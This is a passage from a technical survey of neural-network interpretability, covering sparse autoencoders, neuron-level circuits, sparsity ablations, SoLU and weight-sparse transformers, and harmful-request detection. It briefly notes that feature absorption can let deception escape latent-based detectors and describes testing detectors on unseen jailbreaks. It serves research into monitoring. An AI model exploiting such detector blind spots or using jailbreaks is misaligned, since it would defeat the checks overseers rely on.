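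The theorem about pairs of autoencoders assumes that each one assigns the best possible strengths to its active latents. An autoencoder with a penalty on total strength violates this assumption because it underestimates them. TopK has no such penalty and should fit the assumption better, yet in practice it was the least stable of the four. The theorem's conditions must also exclude cases like "short", where two quite different dictionaries rebuild the activations perfectly. Such hierarchies are common in human concepts, since every dog, for example, is an animal.

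### Useful without being canonical

Leask and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, conclude more modestly that dictionaries are useful ways of dividing up a model's activations, even if no division is the correct one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A researcher studying spelling might want one latent for words that start with L, while someone studying formatting might prefer separate latents for capital and lowercase L.

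None of the experiments undermines this position, because a latent can carry real information about an input even if another run would have divided the activations differently. But the experiments do change what a researcher can claim. "The model has a feature for Supreme Court citations" is a claim about the model, but the evidence for it may be a latent that only one run in nine produces. The claim is much stronger if the latent reappears with other seeds, if changing it has the predicted effect on the output, and if no similar latent appears in a network with random weights.

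The pragmatic position works less well when someone needs to know that a concept is absent. A latent that seems to track deception might fail to activate on a particular kind of deception because a more specific latent has absorbed it, and the examples that activate the general latent most strongly wouldn't reveal the gap. Chanin and colleagues raise this concern about using latents to detect bias or deceptive behaviour. They found absorption at every dictionary size they tested, so choosing a different size doesn't remove the problem.

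## Removing neurons across whole models

A sparse dictionary changes with its seed, size and training method, whereas a network's neurons are the same for everyone who examines it. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because their outputs add up to exactly what the MLP block computes. These advantages matter little if every behaviour depends on most of the neurons. In 2026, researchers therefore measured how many neurons a model needs by ablating the others, setting their activations to zero or to an average value.

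### A circuit for "does" and "do"

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons behind subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should give "does" a higher probability than "do". The researchers paired each sentence with one that called for the other form, such as "The athletes that the managers like". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it.

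They measured the model's preference by m, its score for the right verb form minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activation and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m_full comes from the intact model and m_none from a model with all the neurons averaged. If the intact model prefers "does" by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.6 and the fully averaged model by 0, faithfulness is 0.9. In a second test, they averaged the circuit's neurons and left all the others running. The same ratio, which they call completeness, should then be close to 0. This test catches redundancy. A circuit like Radford and colleagues' sentiment unit might do well on faithfulness and badly on completeness, because other units repeat its information.

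Arora and colleagues count a neuron at each token as a separate unit. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so there are about 2.75 million units to choose from in a six-token sentence.

Arora and colleagues found that circuit size depended heavily on which activations they used. Earlier comparisons with sparse autoencoders had used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, which is a residual-stream vector. Unlike the neuron basis, those coordinates aren't privileged by the architecture, and each neuron writes to nearly all of them, so keeping one neuron's contribution can require thousands of coordinates. Using the activations inside the block instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, though still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder latents.

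### Sharing out the credit

Nobody can test every subset of 2.75 million units, so Arora and colleagues estimated how much each unit contributed and kept those with the highest estimates. They first used integrated gradients, which Dai and colleagues had used to search for knowledge neurons. Arora's team moved each neuron's activation in ten steps from its value on the twin sentence to its value on the original. The estimates can be noisy in deep models, and each step needs its own backward pass, which works back from the output to calculate how sensitive the output is to every activation.

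A newer method, RelP, needs only one backward pass. It simplifies the model's nonlinear steps by treating part of each as a constant. For example, the SiLU function is x·σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function. At x = −1.28 its output is −0.28, but the function is at its minimum there, so its slope is zero and the input times the ordinary gradient is also zero. RelP freezes σ(x) at its current value of 0.22, so the input times the slope becomes −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28, which equals the output. RelP also freezes the attention weights and the rescaling steps. A gated neuron multiplies two values read from the residual stream, and attributing the full product to both would count it twice, so RelP halves each attribution.

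With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the gap with the autoencoders closed. The tests ran on the original model, so errors in RelP's approximation could only make the circuits look worse. The scoring rules may also have helped the autoencoders a little, because their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a single unit, even though it may contain much that nobody can interpret.

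The result covers only a narrow behaviour. The score m compares two words, so a circuit could get a perfect score while ranking some nonsense word above both. The averaged neurons probably also help, because their averages keep whatever the sentences in the dataset have in common, such as a verb coming next. The 200 neurons then have to supply little more than whether the subject is singular or plural.

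A small set of neurons can also involve many connections. When Arora and colleagues traced the connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to get above 80 per cent faithfulness.

### The case for transcoders

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda argued in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) that MLP blocks make circuits hard to trace. An autoencoder latent usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. The latent's effect on a latent after the next MLP block therefore passes through many nonlinearities at once and varies with the input.

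They replaced the block with a transcoder, a wider and sparser network that learns to imitate what the block computes. Each transcoder latent reads the residual stream with one fixed vector e and writes to it with another fixed vector d. The direct effect of latent i on a later latent j is then

(strength of i on this input) × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The second factor is the same for every input, so researchers can read it from the weights.

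Neurons already have fixed vectors for reading and writing, although a gated neuron reads with two. A transcoder adds sparsity, since only a few of its latents are active on each token. The experiments on Llama weaken this argument for transcoders by showing that a few neurons can account for a behaviour even if many others are active. Arora and colleagues also list problems with learned dictionaries that neurons avoid. The dictionaries leave reconstruction errors, they split and absorb features, and researchers have to train more of them to follow a model through training.

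The main experiments compare neurons only with autoencoders, so they don't show that neurons beat transcoders. Arora and colleagues note that nobody had compared transcoders with neurons selected by their contribution to the output either. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic traced circuits with cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several later layers, but their neuron baseline selected neurons by how active they were.

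### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The evidence on transcoders comes instead from a case study. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders to study how a model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues studied how neurons in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B handle the same kind of question. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, written by an automated system in 2024. The 23 neurons fell into six groups that matched Lindsey and colleagues' categories: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

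The researchers then multiplied each group's activations by a constant between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes made sense. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of a single neuron from the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions of this type.

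That is good evidence that some neurons have a clear and consistent effect, but weaker evidence that the 257 neurons are readable, because the researchers chose the 23 for their meaningful descriptions and knew which categories to expect. They had also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand. Some of the 23 fit their groups only loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one "say Austin" neuron has the description "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and say researchers need better ways to group and describe them.

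### Cutting 92 per cent of the activations

We can learn little from a circuit for one behaviour about how many neurons the model needs for ordinary text. Tigges and colleagues studied that question in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their paper accompanies the essay in which Cammarata estimated that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job.

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer, a router chooses a few of many small MLPs, called experts, to process each token. Another, the shared expert, processes every token. The inneratom-ai (2026) post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* reports that, for each token and layer, the Goodfire researchers kept the strongest 320 activations among the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. They did not zero any neurons in the shared expert.

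The model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. A language model's loss is the average over tokens of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An increase of this size would raise a loss of 2.0 to 2.058, and the perplexity from 7.4 to 7.8. Tigges and colleagues describe the effect on the model's capabilities as modest.

However, a small average increase in loss can include large increases on a few tokens. If one token in 100 bore all of the hypothetical increase of 0.058, its loss would rise by 5.8, and its correct next word would become about 330 times less likely. Features that matter on one token in 100 are the ones that superposition should push into weak or shared activations. Researchers would have to look at the distribution of losses rather than the mean to find out whether the damage is spread out or concentrated.

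The selection is made separately for each token, so a neuron that makes no difference on one token may be among the strongest on the next. The result therefore also doesn't mean that 92.2 per cent of the neurons are dispensable. Over a large sample of text, Tigges and colleagues find that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd.

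### Modes instead of topics

Tigges and colleagues sort a neuron's firings by what the neuron does in the network, whereas most earlier audits sorted them by the text on which they occurred. For a given firing, they trace which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, and they call the result a subcircuit. They then cluster the neuron's subcircuits and call each cluster a "mode". Two firings on quite different texts can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both.

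The dominant groups of functions that they find in most neurons are modes in this sense. When a neuron has more than one mode that matters, it has only a few. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare "Tornado" mode.

Modes are a better basis for calling a neuron clean than an auditor's sense of whether two topics are related, because the connections exist whether or not anyone can name them. The clustering still requires some judgement. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found probably gets its input from different neurons for the password cracker and for the Gospel, although its output does the same thing in both cases. Whether it has one mode or two will depend on how much weight the clustering gives to inputs and to outputs.

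Weighting modes by their effect also makes rare ones count for less. Someone who searched the labels for tornadoes would miss the Colorado neuron, just as someone who searched for HTTP requests would miss the neuron labeled "citations".

Clusters turn up in almost any data, so a small number of modes needs a comparison. Tigges and colleagues include baselines that use random directions instead of neurons. A random direction in activation space mixes many neurons, each with its own connections, so its firings should fall into more modes, or into modes that are harder to describe. If random directions produced modes as few and as easy to describe as those of neurons, the result would come from the method or the text. The difference between neurons and random directions therefore matters more for the claim that neurons are special than the number of modes does. Even a large difference would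 leave open whether learned directions do better than neurons, since random directions are a weak baseline.

### How much a description predicts

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then gave each description to a second model, which used it to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.

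This test is much easier than the one Bills and colleagues set in 2023, which required predicting the activation on each token. Random text is rarely related to the neuron's subject, so a vague description would often be good enough. "American places" would probably pass as a description of the Colorado neuron, because most random passages don't mention any. Using passages about Utah instead would make the test harder.

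Accuracy of 95 per cent can also leave a description almost useless as a search tool. Suppose the judge catches 95 per cent of the passages in which a neuron fires and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, then 100,000 passages contain 100 real cases. The judge finds 95 of them, along with about 5,000 false alarms, so fewer than 2 per cent of its hits are correct. That share would be much higher if most of the judge's errors were misses instead.

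The second test is closer to what an interpretability researcher needs. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, measured the damage, and then replaced the neuron with a simulation based only on its description. The simulation covered the neuron's strong activations, token by token, and undid 73 per cent of the damage that the method could undo. If the method could undo at most 80 per cent of the total damage, for example, the simulation undid 58 per cent of the total.

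Replacing a neuron with a simulation based on its description tests whether the description captures what the model uses, which a correlation does not. But it covers only one neuron at a time, whereas Bricken and colleagues replaced a whole layer with their dictionary's reconstructions. A comparable experiment would replace all the neurons in a layer with simulations at once, and the errors might add up or cancel out.

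In a third test, the descriptions helped the agents write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is impressive because the researchers couldn't have found such text by searching the corpus. But the test mostly confirms what makes a neuron fire most strongly, and provides less evidence about its weaker activations.

### Twenty-three models

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. In a study self-published on 28 November 2026, inneratom-ai tested whether they hold for others. The study covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six are mixture-of-experts models and 17 are dense, meaning that every neuron processes every token. For each model, inneratom-ai allowed the loss to rise by 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

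In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold, from about 14,000 (out of about 37,000) to about 286,000 (out of 1.33 million).

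The table gives the same figures for the other families. I calculated the last column, which adjusts for some families covering a much wider range of sizes than others.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons kept per token | Rise | Rise per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 1.6× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 1.5× |
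| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 1.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.2× |

The number of neurons needed rises in every family, but more slowly than the number of parameters. Some of the rise may come from the test itself, which lets the loss increase by 2.9 per cent. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so their absolute allowance is smaller. A loss of 3.0 may rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2.0 may rise by only 0.058. The larger model has to stay closer to its original predictions, which should take more neurons. Repeating the study with the same absolute allowance for every model would show how much of the trend this explains.

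Counting the shared expert also changes Goodfire's own figure. inneratom-ai reports that the model then keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, which implies a shared expert of roughly 510 neurons per layer, since (320 + 510) / (4,096 + 510) is 18 per cent. Some of those 510 are weak, so not all of them need to be kept. When inneratom-ai ranked the shared and chosen experts' neurons together, 12 per cent, or about 550 per layer on average, were enough to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent.

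A fairer summary is therefore that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B can do without 88 per cent of its active neurons on a given token, which is still a much larger share than in any of the dense Gemma models. Arora and colleagues had suggested that architectures are moving towards sparser MLPs, partly because mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few experts. But these models skip most of their neurons before anyone measures activations, which also affects how interpretable the remaining neurons look.

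### What the router contributes

A neuron in an expert processes only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Suppose a neuron would respond equally to dogs and to contracts, but the router sends it only tokens about animals. Anyone who examines its activations will see it respond only to dogs.

inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective, in the sense that their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. To see whether the router was special, the study grouped the same tokens with k-means instead. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons then looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent cleanness therefore comes from sorting the tokens first.

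The router is part of the network, so a neuron that never receives text about contracts is correctly labeled a dog neuron for practical purposes. But it would be a mistake to credit the neuron itself for this selectivity, or to expect neurons in a dense model to look as clean. The result also may not apply to Goodfire's model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, and inneratom-ai hasn't run the control on it.

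### Sparse and still unreadable

Even if these counts are all right, they don't measure readability. In the hypothetical layer that gives each of 4,096 features a different pair of its 512 neurons, at most ten neurons fire when five features are active. A researcher could set the other 98 per cent to zero without changing anything, yet hardly any of the ten would have a usable label. Superposition depends on features being sparse, so finding that few neurons matter on each token isn't evidence against it.

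Sparsity makes a network easier to interpret if its neurons also have good labels, because the reader has fewer labels to combine. The descriptions and modes are therefore better evidence for Goodfire's position than the 92.2 per cent figure.

Ablation by strength also assumes that weak activations are unimportant, which can be wrong for particular abilities. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* looks at the sums that neurons compute before the nonlinearity. Functions such as SiLU turn a negative sum into a small negative output rather than zero. The paper reports that setting only the negative sums to zero, in a small set of neurons with an unusual distribution of sums, badly damaged the model's grammar. Doing the same to a much larger number of ordinary neurons had an equal effect on perplexity, but left the grammar mostly intact and did more harm to other abilities.

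A gated neuron can also have a positive activation when its gate is nominally closed. If the gate's reading is −1.28, SiLU gives −0.28, and multiplying that by −5 from the other reading gives an activation of +1.4. Tigges and colleagues devote part of their paper to restoring reasoning with "double-negative" activations, presumably of this kind, which suggests that keeping only the strongest activations impairs the model's reasoning somewhat.

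Studying neurons one at a time can also miss interactions between them. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports that activations in Gemma-2-2B are widely spread, yet small sets of neurons act as causal choke points. Its estimates of neurons' contributions worked well for picking candidates but overpredicted the effect of changing larger sets, because of normalisation and downstream interactions. The roles it found were often general, such as suppressing generic tokens, rather than clean concepts. So a list of single-neuron contributions can be accurate for each neuron and still add up to the wrong total. It would also miss any meaning that exists only in a combination of neurons, which was Nanda's concern.

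The choice of text matters as well. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that people want interpretability most for unexpected behaviour, and asks whether Goodfire's results would hold on unusual inputs. The post suggests testing gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A cut that raises the loss by 2.9 per cent on ordinary text might do far more damage on these. The post also proposes that an explanation should tell you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would, a standard that isn't met by detecting that a Colorado neuron fires on a text about Colorado.

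Reading a label for each of the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token would take more than three days at one label per second. Researchers can write each label once and reuse it, as Shone and Dunlap do when they search for neurons to use as detectors. An attribution method can also narrow the list for a particular question. The Texas circuit had 257 neurons, few enough to read in an afternoon. But attribution starts from an output that someone has already decided to explain. A reader checking for anything unexpected has no such output to start from, so the relevant number is 286,000.

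## Avoiding superposition in training or decomposing it afterwards

*Toy Models of Superposition* describes three strategies for dealing with superposition. One is to train the model to give each feature its own neuron, which would make it easier to check 286,000 neurons for anything unexpected. Another is to learn a dictionary from an ordinary model, as Bricken and colleagues did. The third is to reduce superposition in training and then decompose what is left.

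Elhage and colleagues would count either avoiding superposition or decomposing it as a solution if it let researchers list all of a model's features. If a model has no superposition and its features line up with neurons, listing the neurons lists the features. If a model does have superposition, someone who knew all the feature directions could use compressed sensing to rewrite its activations as those of a larger model without superposition. In theory, then, both approaches produce the same list. In practice, avoiding superposition may make the model less capable or require more compute, while decomposing it doesn't change the model but may get the features wrong.

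### What a network saves by sharing neurons

Penalizing the total activation of the middle layer was enough to remove superposition from the toy models, but the loss rose, roughly because the network dropped its less important features. Elhage and colleagues expected removing superposition to hurt performance a lot in language models, where features are very sparse and a model that shares neurons among features might perform as well as a much larger one that doesn't.

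The extra compute needed to avoid superposition depends on whether the model computes neurons that don't fire. The hypothetical neuron for citations, Korean text and HTTP requests fires seven times in 2,000 tokens. Three separate neurons would fire four times, twice and once, which is also seven in total. An ordinary transformer computes every neuron on every token, so three neurons take three times as much compute as one. If a model spent compute only on neurons that fire, the three separate neurons would take no more compute than the shared one.

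Mixture-of-experts models skip whole blocks of neurons on each token, so Elhage and colleagues expected them to have less superposition than dense models. They also suggested that superposition might explain why mixture-of-experts models had not done better by 2022, since a dense network that shares neurons among features already exploits the same sparsity.

The evidence for this prediction is thin. Cammarata reports that neurons in dense and mixture-of-experts models are about equally readable. The router sorts tokens before the experts see them, so expert neurons should be somewhat easier to read even if both kinds of model had the same amount of superposition. Equal readability therefore doesn't suggest that mixture-of-experts models have less superposition. But his audits check whether each neuron has one main job and don't measure superposition directly.

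### Softmax linear units

Three months before the toy models, many of the same researchers had tried to make a transformer's neurons readable by changing its activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, started from GeLU, a common choice that multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. Their replacement, SoLU, makes that number depend on the other neurons too:

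SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / (exp(x₁) + exp(x₂) + …)

The neurons in a layer now compete, and large inputs suppress small ones. For example, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4, but SoLU turns the first into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0) and the second into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. The feature on a single neuron keeps 95 per cent of its strength, while the one spread over four neurons keeps 25 per cent. Training should therefore favour features that line up with neurons.

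On its own, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm after SoLU, a standard step that subtracts a vector's average and divides by its spread. The new models, which ranged from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, performed as well as ordinary ones 0.95 to 1.05 times their size. Training was less than 1 per cent slower.

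To measure readability, some of the paper's authors rated 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They had one to two minutes per neuron to read text on which it fired strongly and find a single rule that explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 35 per cent of ordinary neurons and about 60 per cent of SoLU neurons. With 64 layers, the shares were 33 and 42 per cent (20 and 25 of 60 neurons), a difference small enough that it could be chance. In a 16-layer model, adding LayerNorm without SoLU gave about half of the gain.

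The raters saw the activations before LayerNorm, but the rest of the model reads them afterwards. LayerNorm turns both (2, 0, 2, 0) and (0.2, 0, 0.2, 0) into (1, −1, 1, −1), so it can restore what SoLU had shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspected that their models had two kinds of features: those that sat on single neurons and dominated the activations when present, and those that were spread over many neurons and looked negligible until LayerNorm rescaled them.

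One author tested this on a neuron for the words "left" and "right". He sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description, and found many more unrelated ones among the weak activations after LayerNorm than before it. The evidence is informal because he did not sort the examples blind, but it is what one would expect if the weak activations contained hidden features. Elhage and colleagues warned that looking only at the SoLU activations could give someone a "false sense" of understanding all the features.

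They also took the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence for superposition, since the models improved once features could overlap again. But they originally added LayerNorm to keep activations at a sensible scale and make training easier, which could explain part of the recovery.

SoLU helped in practice. The researchers had made almost no progress on the earliest MLP layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found neurons there that they could describe, such as three that fire on the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively. They later became more pessimistic about the ratings because a neuron's strong activations can be clean while its weak ones are mixed. They thought this mismatch was especially likely when a design pushes strong activations to be clean.

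### Different networks with the same loss

Training can also produce polysemantic neurons that the network doesn't need. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) used a random projection to compress 512 artificial features, about eight of them active at a time, into 64 numbers. A network with one layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, two for every feature, had to recover the original 512.

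For each neuron, they divided its response to its strongest feature by its total response to all features. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to two features scores 0.5. They called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of the steps in training, reached the same loss with very different neurons. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron, and another five had two.

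The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which filter out interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started every bias near −1. At first no neuron fired, which kept training from starting, so they added a slight pull towards zero that raised the biases until some neurons did. They switched the pull off for the second half of training. The networks then became mostly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss.

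Some polysemantic neurons always remained, and their number grew with the size of the input. There were 33 with 32 input numbers, 65 with 64 and 130 with 128. Together they computed a roughly linear function that adjusted the network's confidence in its output. An auditor who labelled neurons one at a time would have marked all 65 as not understood, although the researchers could explain them as a group.

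These networks had more than enough neurons, so a shortage can't have caused their polysemanticity. This agrees with Lecomte and colleagues' finding that features can share neurons by accident, so better training could remove some polysemanticity without hurting performance. In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, the more monosemantic networks did slightly worse than the others with 256, 384 or 512 neurons, but better with more than 512. When about 128 features were active at once, twice the number of inputs, hardly any neurons were monosemantic.

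Copying this in a language model would require more neurons than features, and nobody knows how many features there are. Wider layers also take more compute. Jermyn and colleagues tried to offset this by removing connections at random, but removing even a modest share raised the loss so much that ordinary layers did better for the same compute.

### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

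In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, so training determined which connections remained. They gradually lowered the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A neuron that reads a residual stream of 4,096 numbers would then have about four input connections. Spreading a concept over many neurons requires more connections than the model has, so training should lead the model to keep each concept in a few places.

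Gao and colleagues measured interpretability with 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a set loss, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. They fixed everything outside the circuit at its average over the training data. This is stricter than Arora and colleagues' test for "does" and "do", which used averages from sentences of the same kind as those being tested.

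The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. The well-known neurons for sentiment and facts never clearly passed that test.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Near the end of the model, an attention module uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the place where the string ends.

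Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. From this mechanism, Gao and colleagues predicted two kinds of mistake. A long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket. A stray open bracket in an earlier comment would raise the average, so the model would close a flat list with two. The full model made both mistakes, which is strong evidence for the explanation because researchers would have been unlikely to look for them without it.

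The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day of one person's work. Even in these circuits, some units had more than one meaning on other code. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other jobs, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition among small groups of units may be useful to a network. Another possibility is that their models were too narrow, since their layers were thousands of units wide, while autoencoders can have millions of latents.

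For the same capability, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense one. Adding more zero weights while keeping the number of nonzero ones fixed improved both capability and interpretability, but Gao and colleagues couldn't get past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. By comparison, the largest SoLU model had 50 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues think their models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

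They see some hope in combining the two kinds of sparsity, so that a mixture-of-experts model with few connections could keep more weights without using superposition. Barez and colleagues list other designs meant to be interpretable, including sparse-attention models and Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. The latter learn a separate curve for each connection instead of applying one fixed nonlinearity at each neuron.

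### A retrained InceptionV1

Cammarata claims that none of this is necessary, at least for image classifiers. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has now retrained it with the same model size and training data, but with architectural changes that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. By his account, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret, and so is most of the rest of the network.

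Interpretable neurons are easy to find in InceptionV1's last layer. The layer has about 1,000 neurons and the network sorts images into about 1,000 classes, so nearly every class could have its own neuron. A language model has no such short list of things to tell apart. Cammarata's result also depends on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

His versions of different sizes provide a better test, because the smaller ones have less room. Their sizes span a 300-fold range, and he finds all of them broadly readable. He says a smaller network has one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one has a neuron for each kind, but it doesn't put unrelated things together. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in SoLU language models, where a neuron for hexadecimal numbers in a small model seemed to split into neurons for individual characters in a larger one.

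If the small network can no longer tell a convertible from a sports car, it has learned coarser concepts, as Cammarata says. If it still can, the information must be stored outside a general car neuron, perhaps in a combination of neurons that each seem to respond to a single concept. Comparing the networks' accuracy on similar classes would help to decide between these explanations.

Instead of retraining a network, researchers can decompose the original. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers, which researchers had considered its most readable. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors that weren't apparent from single neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. The retrained network could also have features that researchers would miss by reading its neurons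 one by one.

### How the routes compare

| Approach | Loss of capability | Cost | Existing models | Where features could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | Little or none up to 50 billion parameters | Under 1% slower training | No | Weak activations that LayerNorm enlarges |
| More neurons and negative starting biases | None in toy models if neurons outnumber features | Grows with the number of neurons | No | A small group of mixed neurons |
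| Weight-sparse training | Severe for the same compute | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | No | Small groups of units, and behaviour outside the 20 tasks |
| Retrained InceptionV1 | Probably none, as the changes were meant to help learning | Retraining the model | No | Combinations of clean-looking neurons |
| Sparse dictionary afterwards | None for the model itself | A second network for each layer studied | Yes | Reconstruction error and absorbed features |
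| Sparse model linked to a dense one | None for the dense model | Training the sparse model | Yes, in small tests | Whatever the link fails to carry over |

The best argument for avoiding superposition is that researchers can then study the model itself, rather than a learned dictionary whose size and random seed affect which features it finds. Even a weak model without superposition would be useful for testing sparse autoencoders. If researchers knew that each of its neurons represented one feature, they could rotate its activations, train an autoencoder on them, and check whether it recovers the original neurons.

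However, training a model to look readable rewards moving features to places the readability measure doesn't cover. This seems to have happened with SoLU's weak activations. It is less of a concern for Cammarata's retrained network, because the changes were not meant to make neurons readable and training did not reward hiding features. If his result holds in language models, his approach would be the easiest.

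Decomposing a model after training works on models people already use. Elhage and colleagues thought that a company spending millions of dollars on a model would be hard to persuade to spend millions more for the same performance, and models have become much more expensive since. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a model for misleading an autoencoder, because it doesn't use the autoencoder's results. But the researcher has to guess how many features to look for, and decomposition doesn't reduce the superposition that ordinary training produced.

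*Toy Models of Superposition* points out that if training has settled on the amount of superposition that gives the lowest loss, a slightly smaller amount must give nearly the same loss. This supports reducing superposition somewhat in training and decomposing the rest afterwards. If the extra loss grows with the square of the amount removed, for example, removing a tenth of the superposition would add only a hundredth as much loss as removing all of it. A mild penalty on activations might achieve this reduction without changing the architecture.

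Gao and colleagues tried another combination, training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at every layer that translate activations between the two. In a test with a four-layer dense model, they used a prompt containing a double-quoted string and changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark. Translating this change through the bridge sharply raised the dense model's probability of writing a single-quote character. A similar edit to the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

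Bridging a frontier model across everything it does would take far too much compute. Gao and colleagues propose doing it only for a narrow range of important text, such as text involving deception or refusals. That could make the amount of compute manageable, but researchers would have to choose the text in advance, and they would learn nothing from the sparse model about features that are active only on other text.

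## Neurons, dictionaries and probes on practical tasks

Whether a neuron or a latent has one meaning depends partly on who is judging. Practical tasks leave less room for judgement, because a detector either catches a harmful request or misses it. Researchers have mostly compared units on detection, which uses a unit's activation to identify some property of the text, and on steering, which changes the unit to change what the model writes.

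Neurons and dictionary latents are available before anyone chooses a task. The main alternative for detection, the linear probe, needs labelled examples to learn a list of weights p. It then computes p · x plus a constant for each activation vector x. A probe can use every neuron in a layer, and once trained it takes almost no compute to run.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar wording

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' requests. They cared most about generalisation, so their hardest test used jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training) of kinds absent from the detectors' training data.

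Researchers had reason to expect dictionaries to do well here. An ordinary probe has thousands of weights and can fit accidental patterns in its training data. If the harmful examples are longer than the harmless ones, for instance, the probe may partly learn to detect length. A probe that can use only a few interpretable latents is less able to fit such patterns.

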